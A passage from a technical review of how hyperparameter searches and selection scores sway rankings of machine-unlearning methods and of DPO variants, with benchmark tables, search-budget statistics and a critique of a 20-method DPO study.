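IDK trains the model to answer "I don't know", and GA is gradient ascent without a retain loss. On LLaVA, the best learning rate for IDK was 200 times the best rate for GA, so no single rate could have suited both. In one test of IDK on Qwen, only the highest of the four rates worked, and the other three left the model's knowledge of fruits almost unchanged after eight epochs.

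IDK ranks high partly because its training taught the model more about the concepts it was meant to keep. On LLaVA, IDK raised the average on these concepts from 56.8 to 71.0, because the test asks for the same facts as the retain questions in training. KL Min's retain loss holds the model to its original answers, and its average rose only to 57.6. IDK finished 0.4 points ahead of KL Min, so it would have ranked lower without this gain. GADiff's lead is less affected, because most of its advantage over KL Min comes from forgetting. It averaged 1.7 on the concepts to forget, compared with 23.6 for KL Min.

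### Whether the search favoured some methods

In GEMMU, the range of learning rates searched may matter more than differences in search budget or in how researchers choose the winning setting. Of the 16 rates that Chew and colleagues chose, 11 were the highest they had tried, so the best rate for those methods may lie above the range.

This matters most for KL Min, which fell from third place on LLaVA to seventh on Qwen. The highest learning rate in its range was 0.00005 on LLaVA but only 0.00002 on Qwen. On Qwen it barely changed the model, lowering the average score on concepts to forget from 73.0 to 70.9. KL Min had also looked ineffective on LLaVA at a low rate, so its fall in the ranking may reflect the narrower range. But a higher rate could also have ruined the model, and it would take another run to find out.

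The order of the top two methods on Qwen is uncertain for the same reason. SCRUB led GADiff by 5.3 points, but the learning rates tried for GADiff only went up to 0.00001, a fifth of its best rate on LLaVA. The rates tried for SCRUB went up to 0.0001 on both models. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

The search gave some methods more chances to improve than others. It tried four learning rates for each of the eight methods that use one, and three values of one additional setting for NPO, SCRUB and RMU. For KL Min and GADiff, it varied only the learning rate, not the weight on the retain loss. The search did not tune NPO, SCRUB and RMU thoroughly either, because Chew and colleagues varied the additional settings only at a learning rate of 0.00001. The final SCRUB model used ten times that rate and the final RMU models five times, and the best value of the additional setting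 may be different at those higher rates.

### Other models and other settings

A larger experiment supports the main finding. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, ran six methods at three learning rates on three models, producing 234 unlearned models. They trained each model on a set of questions, then measured how far its accuracy after unlearning was from that of a model never trained on the forget set. They added the gaps in forget and retain accuracy, so lower totals are better.

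On LLaVA, the best method differed at each learning rate. Ordinary training on the retain set was best at 0.0001, GADiff at 0.00003, and SalUn at 0.00001. SalUn trains a selected part of the weights on wrong answers, but at the lowest rate, training on random wrong answers without that selection tied with it on one of the two datasets. The rankings at the highest and lowest rates were roughly opposite, with rank correlations of −0.60 and −0.55 (−1 is an exact reversal).

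A method that changes the model little can win this comparison when the other methods badly damage their models, so the win for ordinary training does not show that it forgets well. On one dataset, the original model answered 99% of the forget questions correctly and the comparison model 81%, with almost equal retain accuracy, so leaving the original model unchanged would give a total of only 0.19. At 0.0001, the other five methods lowered forget accuracy far below 81% and also reduced retain accuracy.

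The safe range of learning rates also varied between models. On a Qwen-based model, SalUn and training on random wrong answers already lowered retain accuracy to about 50% at a learning rate of 0.00001. At that rate, most methods barely changed the other two models.

Chen and colleagues tuned ten methods separately on MLLMU-Bench, and GADiff again tied for first place. Its overall score was 0.647, only slightly above the model's 0.622 before unlearning. KL Min came eighth with 0.617. It hardly affected forgetting, and the highest learning rate in its search was 0.00003, below the rate at which it worked in GEMMU. The two benchmarks use different kinds of knowledge, so this rate was not necessarily too low, but it is again hard to tell whether KL Min placed poorly because of the method or because of the search range.

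An unlearning method tuned on one model may need different settings on another. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearning changes the weights that store the unwanted facts. It tuned four methods separately on two text-only models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, which have about one and seven billion parameters. For SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model, the best weight on the retain loss was 0.01 on the smaller model and 0.5 on the larger one. Its learning rate, training length and forget weight were the same on both.

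The settings for OracleGrad also changed between the two models. This method applies the GADiff loss only to the parameters where Boglioni and colleagues had stored the facts to forget. Its forget weight was five times its retain weight on the smaller model, but only twice on the larger one. The best learning rate was half as high on the larger model.

The two OLMo models differ in generation as well as size, so it is unclear which difference changed the best settings. SimNPO's best retain weight differed 50-fold between the models, but a method can perform almost equally well over a wide range of weights, so the other model's value might have worked almost as well. Even with the tuned value, SimNPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points on the larger model, compared with at most 3 on the smaller one. Boglioni and colleagues had chosen the settings using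 questions about driver's licences and email addresses, which would not have revealed this damage.

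## Search budgets and selection scores in OpenUnlearning

Tuning each method separately avoids the problem of shared settings, but the results then depend on how many configurations researchers try and on the score they use to pick the best one. In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues gave eight methods nearly equal numbers of trials. Even so, the last-place method moved to first when they changed how they combined the scores.

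### Why more trials raise the best score

Suppose researchers try n configurations of a method and report only the best result. If a single trial scores x or less with probability F(x), then n independent trials all score x or less with probability F(x)ⁿ. With f as the density of the scores, the expected best score is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n]=\int x\; n\,F(x)^{\,n-1} f(x)\,dx$$

For normally distributed scores, this is the average score plus a number of standard deviations that depends only on n.

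| Trials | 1 | 5 | 20 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average | 0 | 1.16 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

If two equally good methods have scores that average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, researchers who run one 27 times and the other once should expect to report best scores of about 0.60 and 0.50. The search alone produces this gap of 0.10. If they run the second method 20 times, the expected gap falls below 0.01, because the first few trials raise the expected best score the most.

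Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't remove the effect, because a method whose scores vary more gains more from a search. If two methods have the same average score of 0.50 and get 27 trials each, the best score would be 0.54 for a method with a standard deviation of 0.02 and 0.66 for one with 0.08. The more variable method does produce a better model for someone who can run the search, but someone who runs each method once, with settings copied from another project, should expect no difference.

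Part of the best score is also luck. If settings and random seeds contribute equally to the variance, about half of the winning trial's lead over the average comes from its seed and disappears when the model is retrained with a new one. Averaging each configuration's scores over five seeds before picking the winner reduces that share to about a sixth.

Real searches differ from this model in that researchers choose their settings deliberately, neighbouring settings give similar results, and most scores have a ceiling. The figures in the table give the rough size of the effect, but they are too imprecise to subtract from a published score.

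### Eight methods on TOFU

TOFU has 20 questions and answers for each of its 200 invented authors. A model can know about these authors only from fine-tuning on the questions, so researchers can fine-tune a second model without the forget set and use it as an example of perfect unlearning. Dorna and colleagues used the version of the task in which the model has to forget 20 authors, or 400 questions, and ran it on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave each method three scores between 0 and 1:

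- Memorization combines four tests of how much of the forgotten answers the model can still produce. Despite the name, a higher score means that less remains.
- Privacy combines four membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data. The score is high when the attacks give the same results on the unlearned model as on the comparison model.
- Utility combines accuracy on the other authors, real authors and general facts with a check that answers about the forgotten authors are not gibberish. The model scores 1 before unlearning.

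The overall score is the harmonic mean of memorization m, privacy p and utility u:

$$H=\frac{3}{\frac1m+\frac1p+\frac1u}$$

This mean cannot exceed three times the lowest of the three scores. The table shows the results and a ranking score from the paper's appendix that leaves out privacy. The arithmetic means are calculated from the three published scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean (recalculated) | Harmonic mean without privacy |
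|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

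GradDiff removed almost all of the targeted knowledge and preserved most of the model's utility, but its privacy score of 0.003 kept its harmonic mean from exceeding 0.01. With an arithmetic mean, SimNPO stays first and GradDiff rises from last to second. RMU, which trailed SimNPO by only 0.01 on the harmonic mean, drops to fourth.

A good reason to prefer the harmonic mean is that the original model, which has forgotten nothing, scores 0 on it. On an arithmetic mean it would score 0.37, almost as much as IdkNLL, just for keeping its utility.

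But the harmonic mean also hides differences between methods. NPO and IdkNLL tie at 0.15, but NPO made the model forget so much that the attacks could detect it, while IdkNLL, an "I don't know" method, made it forget very little. The privacy score determines most of the ranking, yet it is based on the four membership inference attacks, which had the lowest robustness scores of the twelve unlearning measures Dorna and colleagues tested. They checked, among other things, whether a measure still indicated successful unlearning after they compressed the model to 4-bit precision, which should not bring knowledge back.

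### Selecting on one score and reporting another

For each method, Dorna and colleagues picked the configuration with the best harmonic mean of memorization and utility, and added privacy only for the final table. They could not reasonably use privacy to choose configurations, because the privacy score requires a model trained without the forget set, and a developer who had one would not need unlearning.

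The last column of the table shows this selection score, on which GradDiff ranks first and SimNPO sixth. Both rankings use the same trained models, so the reversal comes entirely from the decision to count privacy.

The comparison model, which has never seen the forget set, scores only 0.31 for memorization, presumably because it can predict some of an answer's wording without knowing the facts. Its utility is 0.99, so its selection score would be about 0.47, lower than that of six of the eight methods. (The appendix gives 0.58 for this model, but that score includes privacy.) Choosing configurations by the selection score therefore favours models that have forgotten more than this ideal model, which then lowers their privacy scores.

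This makes the first and last places in the main ranking hard to interpret. GradDiff came last with the configuration that had the best selection score, and a gentler configuration might have done much better on privacy. SimNPO may have won partly because none of its configurations forgot very much. If one of them had forgotten twice as much at the same utility, Dorna and colleagues would have selected it, and its privacy score would probably have been lower. They have released more than 450 trained models from the project, so other researchers could check how the rejected configurations perform.

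Dorna and colleagues argue that in unlearning, a developer can legitimately keep adjusting a model until it has forgotten the target examples, because the developer knows exactly which examples to remove. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, tuning a model on its test questions is a serious error, because the aim is to do well on new questions. Dorna and colleagues leave open whether the measures used for selection should be separate from those in the final ranking. In the slides for their conference talk, they call the ranking of methods "highly variable" and say it depends heavily on how researchers tune the models.

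### Equal trials and unequal searches

The paper's main text gives 27 trials for every method, but the settings listed in the appendix produce fewer for some methods. Most methods have three settings with three values each, which makes 27 combinations. GradDiff and IdkNLL have two settings, with five learning rates and four weights on the retain loss, which makes 20. SimNPO has four settings, with three learning rates and two values for each of the others, which makes 24. By the calculation above, the difference between 20 and 27 trials amounts to only 0.13 standard deviations.

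How well the trials cover the settings matters more. Trying every combination of five values per setting takes 25 trials for a method with two settings and 625 for a method with four. A budget of about 27 trials therefore allows a fairly thorough search for GradDiff but only a coarse one for SimNPO.

A coarse search can miss good settings for RMU, whose user has to choose which layer to disturb and how strongly. Dorna and colleagues tried layers 6, 11 and 16 with strengths of 1, 10 and 100. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) tuned RMU on the same benchmark and a model of the same size. They searched layers 4 to 12 and a continuous range of strengths, and the best combination was layer 4 with a strength of 4.39, neither of which the earlier search included. They used a different selection score, so these settings might not have helped RMU in OpenUnlearning.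 But RMU finished only 0.01 behind SimNPO there, so a small improvement would have put it first.

Some methods also take longer per trial. Yang and colleagues timed single training runs on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. GradDiff took 10.5 minutes and NPO took 20.5, probably because NPO also has to run a frozen copy of the original model. At these speeds, 27 trials take 4.7 hours for GradDiff and 9.2 hours for NPO. In 4.7 hours, NPO would get only 13 trials, and its expected best score would be about a third of a standard deviation lower than with 27. On three larger models, an NPO run took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long as a GradDiff run.

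Whether to equalise trials or computing time depends on the purpose of the comparison. Developers who pay for the search care about computing time. Researchers who want to know which objective can reach the best result would do better to keep tuning each method until its score stops improving.

### Five hundred runs per method

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, used a much larger budget. Their method, Partial Model Collapse (PMC), never trains the model on the answers to be removed. For each question in the forget set, the model generates several answers, and PMC trains it on the one that differs most from its original answer. Over many rounds, the model's answers drift away from the originals.

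Scholten and colleagues compared PMC with six older methods on TOFU. For each method, they tried 100 configurations with five seeds each (500 runs) and averaged over the seeds, which removes most of the advantage from lucky seeds. But the 100 configurations cover different settings for different methods.

| Method | Learning rates | Training lengths | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 10, from 2 to 20 epochs | None |
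| GradDiff | 2 | 5, from 3 to 20 epochs | 10 retain weights |
| NPO | 1 | 10 epochs only | 10 retain weights and 10 values of β |
| SimNPO | 1 | 10 epochs only | 4 retain weights and 5 values each of β and γ |
| PMC, on Llama | 1 | 15 and 20 epochs | 5 retain weights, 2 numbers of samples and 5 sampling temperatures |

For NPO, the search's 100 configurations varied only two settings. The ten values of β, which controls the shape of NPO's loss, are evenly spaced between 0.05 and 0.2, so neighbouring runs probably gave similar results. The expected best score from these 100 configurations is therefore what far fewer than 100 independent trials would give.

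Scholten and colleagues partly address the concern that longer training gave PMC an advantage. In a separate test on Phi-1.5, a small language model, they varied the training length from 1 to 20 epochs. The older methods stopped improving after about 10 epochs, while forgetting continued to increase with PMC. They tested only one configuration of each method, so NPO might still benefit from longer training with other settings.

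The learning rate is a bigger gap in the search. NPO, SimNPO and PMC all ran only at 0.00001, although changing the learning rate was enough to reverse a ranking in multimodal unlearning. On a smaller Llama model, Yüce and colleagues got their best results at 0.000026 for NPO and 0.000021 for SimNPO. But they used batches twice as large, which often calls for a higher rate, so NPO and SimNPO were not necessarily at a disadvantage in the PMC study. Nobody tuned PMC's learning rate either, and tuning might have improved its results as much as theirs.

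There is less evidence for the largest model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Scholten and colleagues ran each configuration on it only once and left out NPO and DPO because of the compute they require.

Gradient checkpointing was another, unexpected source of variation. It saves memory by recomputing some values during training, and in principle it should not affect the result. But with the same settings and seed, switching it on changed the whole course of unlearning. The experiments used it for Llama and Gemma but not for Phi-1.5, and PMC did best on all three. If only some of the methods in a comparison used it, the comparison would have a confound that few readers would think to look for.

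### Tuning on a cheap stand-in

Yüce and colleagues propose ATWU, an unlearning method based on the fact that most words in a sentence carry none of the information to be forgotten. In an answer about an author's birthplace, for example, that information is in the city's name rather than the grammar. ATWU learns a weight for each word or word fragment during unlearning and applies the forget loss mainly where the weight is high.

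For their main score, another language model grades answers to several paraphrases of each forgotten question, with and without related examples in the prompt, and the worst case counts. The final score is the percentage reduction in this worst-case grade minus the percentage loss on questions whose answers the model should retain. A full evaluation costs about $180 in judge fees, too much to repeat for every trial.

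For the search, they used a cheap stand-in called extraction strength. It measures how little of an answer the model has to see before it completes the rest word for word. If the shortest sufficient beginning has k* of the answer's T tokens, the strength is

$$\text{ES}=1-\frac{k^*}{T}$$

The selection score is the average strength on the retain set minus the average strength on the forget set. Each method got 50 trials on a one-billion-parameter model, starting from the settings its developers recommend. Yüce and colleagues then moved the best configuration to an eight-billion-parameter model and tried five learning rates.

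| Method, on the larger model | Selection score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.956 | 85.9 |
| ATWU | 0.940 | 91.7 |
| WGA | 0.924 | 62.1 |
| SatImp | 0.917 | 75.6 |
| JensUn | 0.910 | 88.3 |
| SimNPO | 0.828 | 62.8 |
| NPO | 0.798 | 43.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.742 | 22.4 |
| DPO | 0.547 | 44.5 |

The selection score separates the weakest methods from the strongest but is unreliable near the top. RMU beat ATWU on the selection score but scored 5.8 points lower on the reported score. JensUn came closer to ATWU, but its answers to ordinary requests had become very repetitive, and its win rate against the original model was 11%, where 50% would mean no change.

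On the smaller model, the mismatch was much larger. ATWU and a method called FUNDIAL had almost the same selection score, 0.717 and 0.712, but their reported scores were 78.1 and 35.4. A measure that cannot distinguish these two models probably cannot identify either method's best configuration. Extraction strength requires an exact match, so a model that changes only the last word of a forgotten answer gets a perfect score for forgetting it.

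Besides being cheaper, a stand-in reduces how much luck inflates the reported scores. The search did not use the judge's grades, so those scores are not the highest of 50 noisy measurements.

The tuning raised RMU's ranking. An earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues had placed it below several NPO- and DPO-type methods on TOFU, but here it beat the best of them by 23 points. Yüce and colleagues attribute the earlier result to poorly chosen settings, especially the layer. RMU may improve further, because its selected layer, 4, was the lowest they tried, and its final learning rate of 0.00022 was close to their upper limit of 0.00024. A wider search could therefore shrink ATWU's lead over it.

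A trial count also leaves out the work developers do before the search begins. ATWU has a penalty that keeps its average word weight near a chosen target. In an ablation on the smaller model, every version with the penalty scored at least 61.2, and every version without it scored at most 50.0. Yüce and colleagues fixed the strength of this penalty in advance, so the 50 trials don't include any experiments they needed to find a good value. Developers usually know their own method better than competing methods, and an equal search budget does not remove that advantage.

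### Better searches and smaller gaps

*Deep Unlearn* (2024), an earlier benchmark of unlearning methods for image classifiers, found that plain fine-tuning became a reliable baseline once its hyperparameters were tuned. This method continues training on the data to be retained, with no loss term for forgetting.

For language models, Yang and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much ordinary tuning misses. They first tuned seven methods on TOFU for seven rounds each. Their alternative trains each method only twice, with default settings and different seeds, then searches for the best weighted average of the two resulting models and the original model. Testing an average takes seconds when extraction strength is the only measure, so the procedure used about 70% less computing time than the seven rounds.

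It also found better models. On the one-billion-parameter Llama model, GradDiff's combined score for forgetting and retention rose from 6.12 with ordinary tuning to 7.36 with the better search. That would have moved GradDiff from sixth place to second if the other methods had kept their ordinary tuning. A paper that used the better search only for its own method could report a similar gain and credit it to a new loss function.

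When every method got the better search, the differences between them shrank.

| Model | Best and worst method after ordinary tuning | Best and worst method after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 7.81 and 5.72 | 8.15 and 7.08 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 8.39 and 5.64 | 8.45 and 7.29 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 8.06 and 6.23 | 8.23 and 6.82 |

On the two smaller models, the gap between the best and worst methods fell by about half or more. Averaging with the original model partly undoes the unlearning, so it is likely to help most where a method has gone too far, as GradDiff often does. But it did not repair GradDiff's writing. On a separate score for answer quality, GradDiff rose only from 0.2 to 1.0 on the smallest model, while SimNPO scored 5.0 even before averaging.

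One method, BS-T, came first on all six models in the study, both after ordinary tuning and after averaging. On the smallest model, it led the next best method by 0.52 points after ordinary tuning and 0.53 after averaging. Weak tuning of the older methods can explain much of BS-T's lead over them, but probably not why it came first.

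## Twenty variants of DPO trained with the same settings

Papers that propose variants of direct preference optimization (DPO) usually report a gain over the original. In March 2026, Li trained plain DPO and 19 variants with the same settings, and none did significantly better than plain DPO. Sharing settings rules out unequal tuning as the source of a gain, but it can put a method at a disadvantage, as it did in multimodal unlearning. SimPO, the variant that did worst, ran with settings far from those its developers recommend.

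### The two losses

For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

Here p_θ is the model in training, p_θ₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model (the reference model), and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each log ratio measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The loss falls as the preferred answer's log ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's.

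The setting β controls how soon the loss stops pushing a pair apart. If Δ is the difference in the inner brackets, the push is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which is 0.5 at the start, when Δ is zero. When Δ reaches 20, this factor has fallen to 0.12 with a β of 0.1, but only to 0.45 with a β of 0.01. A small β therefore lets the model move further from its starting point.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model and divided each log-probability by the answer's length |y| in tokens:

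$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The new setting γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should score higher than the rejected one. Without the division by length, the model would learn to write long, repetitive answers.

The division also puts β on a different scale. DPO adds up log-probabilities over a whole answer, while SimPO averages them over its tokens. For answers of 200 tokens, a total difference of 20 is an average difference of 0.1, so a β that suits DPO is much too small for SimPO.

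### The experiment and its result

Li started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model. The training pairs came from the model's own attempts at problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. Li ran each of the 20 methods five times with different seeds and measured accuracy on 1,319 test questions. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
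|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Eleven of the 19 variants scored above DPO, but the only statistically significant difference from DPO was SimPO's lower score. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes scores by about one percentage point, and model size by about 50. The table does not support a figure as low as one point, because the averages span 12 points even without SimPO.

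### What five seeds can detect

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result significant if this is below 0.05. With 19 comparisons, about one would pass that threshold by luck even if all 20 methods were equally good. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons:

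$$\frac{0.05}{19}\approx 0.0026$$

This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is below the ordinary threshold but above this one.

The correction lowers statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If a variant's scores vary as much, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 2.27 × √(2/5), or 1.4 points. To be significant at the corrected threshold, an observed difference must be at least 4.3 times that, or about 6 points. For the test to detect a true difference 80% of the time, that difference must be nearly 8 points.

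Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a one-point difference. With the standard deviation in the table, the power is only about 10% before the correction and 1% after it. The test is so weak that even AlphaPO's eight-point deficit was not significant.

No variant beat DPO significantly, but this is much weaker than showing that all variants are equal to DPO. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Reliably detecting a four-point lead at the corrected threshold would take about twelve seeds per method.

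Four of the 19 p-values are below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about one. All four would narrowly pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a more lenient correction that limits the expected share of false findings, if that limit were set at 10%. But all 19 comparisons use the same five DPO runs, so if those runs happened to go badly, every variant would look better than it is.

ORPO's lead is also plausible because its loss includes a term for ordinary training on the preferred answer. In a related experiment, Li found that ordinary training on correct solutions scored 54.4%, higher than DPO or any of the three variants tested. Meng and colleagues also measured GSM8K accuracy, after training on general conversation. ORPO beat DPO by 11 to 20 points on three of their four starting models and lost by 3.5 points on the fourth. The researchers suspect that the ordinary training term protects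 mathematical ability.

### SimPO with a beta of 0.1

According to Li, the 20 methods ran with their published default settings. But the paper's list of settings gives SimPO a β of 0.1, the same as DPO, and a γ of 0.5. SimPO's developers searched β values of 2.0 and 2.5. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched the same two values and chose 2.5 for all four of its models. *Dr. SoW* (2024), which uses SimPO to compare ways of labelling preference data, searched β values between 10 and 18.

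| Source | β | γ | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Meng and colleagues, four models | 2.0–2.5 | 0.3–1.6 | 0.12–0.8 |
| Pan and colleagues, four models | 2.5 | 1.0–1.4 | 0.4–0.56 |
| *Dr. SoW* | 10–18 | 3–5.4 | 0.3 |

A pair meets the margin when the average log-probability of the preferred answer's tokens exceeds that of the rejected answer's tokens by γ/β. With a ratio of 0.5, the preferred answer's tokens have to be about 1.6 times as likely as the rejected answer's, on average. With a ratio of 5, they have to be about 150 times as likely, which is hardly achievable.

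With such a low β, the push on a pair also barely weakens as the answers move apart. If d is the difference in average log-probability, the push is proportional to σ(γ − βd). As d goes from 0 to 2, the push falls by 94% with a β of 2 and a γ of 1, but by only 8% with the settings in the 20-method experiment. SimPO would then keep pushing apart answers that were already well separated, without a reference model to limit the damage.

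In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed a collapse under similar conditions. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with SimPO on pairs of answers that differed little in reward. With a β of 2, the model's win rate was 49.5% when γ was 1, 46.9% when γ was 3 and only 3.2% when γ was 6. With γ at 6, the push falls by just 12% over the same range of d. They were proposing a replacement for SimPO, so they had a reason to look for settings that break it, but the experiment shows that a poor γ can ruin a run.

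Unsuitable settings may not explain all of SimPO's 11.5-point deficit. When Meng and colleagues tuned both methods, SimPO was within a point of DPO on GSM8K for two models and five to seven points behind for the other two. The deficit in the 20-method experiment seems specific to GSM8K. On MATH, a harder set of problems, SimPO scored 26.7% and DPO 26.5% at the same model size.

Tuning every variant seems feasible, although Li argues that it would have required too many runs. Trying nine configurations of each method once, then running the best configuration with five seeds, would take 280 runs. At the paper's reported average GPU time per run, training and testing would take roughly 155 GPU-hours, compared with about 235 for the whole study.

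### The seed bug and the reversal at 7 billion parameters

Li also compared plain DPO, SimPO, two other variants and ordinary training at four model sizes. After these runs, Li discovered a bug in the software component that orders the training examples. It had ignored the seed, so runs with different seeds used the examples in the same order and almost always produced identical results.

An appendix lists the runs that Li repeated after fixing the bug. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li ran each of the five methods three more times. The ranking stayed the same, but DPO's accuracy fell from 51.2% to an average of 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. Changing the order of the examples can therefore shift a score by several points. All three IPO runs (52.0% to 52.5%) beat all three DPO runs (48.2% to 49.6%).

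At 3 billion parameters, DPO had two runs under the corrected procedure and the other methods had one run each. SimPO's new score and one of DPO's match the original scores to two decimal places, so they may come from the original runs. The appendix reports no repeats at 0.5 or 7 billion parameters.

It is unclear how much the bug affected the experiment with 20 methods. According to another appendix, 12 of the 20 each ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds. Identical training should produce identical answers, because the tests used no random sampling, yet every method in the results table has a spread of at least 0.6 points. If some methods had only one independent run, their p-values mean little.

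At 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from last to first place with the same β and γ.

| Method | 1.5 billion, repeated runs | 7 billion, strict scoring | 7 billion, flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The ranking at 7 billion parameters is based on effectively one run per method and also depends on the scoring rule. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible scoring looks for the number elsewhere in the text. Under flexible scoring, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal.

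SimPO's result at this size shows that a β of 0.1 is not always ruinous. The setting may still have been harmful at 1.5 billion parameters, because a method's best settings can change with model size.

### How DPO's best settings change

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, studied this for plain DPO. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using every combination of three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They then added other combinations that looked promising, for a total of 18 on the 4-billion-parameter model.

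On that model, the best and worst configurations were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a rating scale from chess, and this gap means that the better model's answer would win about 84.5% of the time. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%. The gap between configurations was larger than the gain from using DPO, and the worst configurations made the model worse.

The ranking of the nine shared configurations depended on model size. For conversation quality, the rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.70, and those at 4, 8 and 14 billion had correlations of 0.48 to 0.82 with one another. Every correlation between the two smaller sizes and the three larger ones was negative. Mahadik and colleagues found that the configuration with the best overall score at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion.

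This offers another explanation for SimPO's rise in the earlier study. One fixed configuration may have suited different losses at different model sizes, so the reversal may partly reflect the settings. The two studies used different data and generations of Qwen, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Plain DPO may not have had good settings in the 20-method experiment either. In the landscape study, a β of 0.01 gave the best overall performance on the main dataset at every size. This was the lowest value in the grid and a tenth of the value Li used. The best β for GSM8K pairs could be different, since the best configuration in the landscape study changed with the training data.

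The usual shortcut for choosing settings did not work. Developers often pick the configuration with the lowest validation loss, the training loss measured on examples held back from training. Mahadik and colleagues measured the cost of such a choice as

$$\text{regret}=\frac{Z_{\text{best}}-Z_{\text{chosen}}}{Z_{\text{best}}-Z_{\text{worst}}}$$

where Z is a model's average standardized score over a group of tests. Regret is 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. Choosing by validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on conversation tests and 0.50 on tests with fixed answers. A random choice would do about as well if the scores were evenly spread. On the smallest model, the lowest loss picked the worst configuration for conversation.

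β appears inside the loss, so losses at different values of β are not comparable. Even at a fixed β, the correlation between low loss and overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67. Short trial runs predicted performance better. The ranking of configurations after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking.

No single test can replace the validation loss, because the best settings differ from test to test. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for conversation and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for fixed-answer tests. Each configuration had only one training seed, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be noise.

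### Comparisons that tune each method

Meng and colleagues tuned SimPO, DPO and seven other methods separately. They report each method's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and the score is corrected for answer length. Pan and colleagues later tuned DPO and SimPO on four other models and used the same test.

| Starting model | Source | DPO | SimPO |
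|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | Meng and colleagues | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | Meng and colleagues | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | Meng and colleagues | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | Meng and colleagues | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | Pan and colleagues | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | Pan and colleagues | 24.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | Pan and colleagues | 36.3% | 33.8% |
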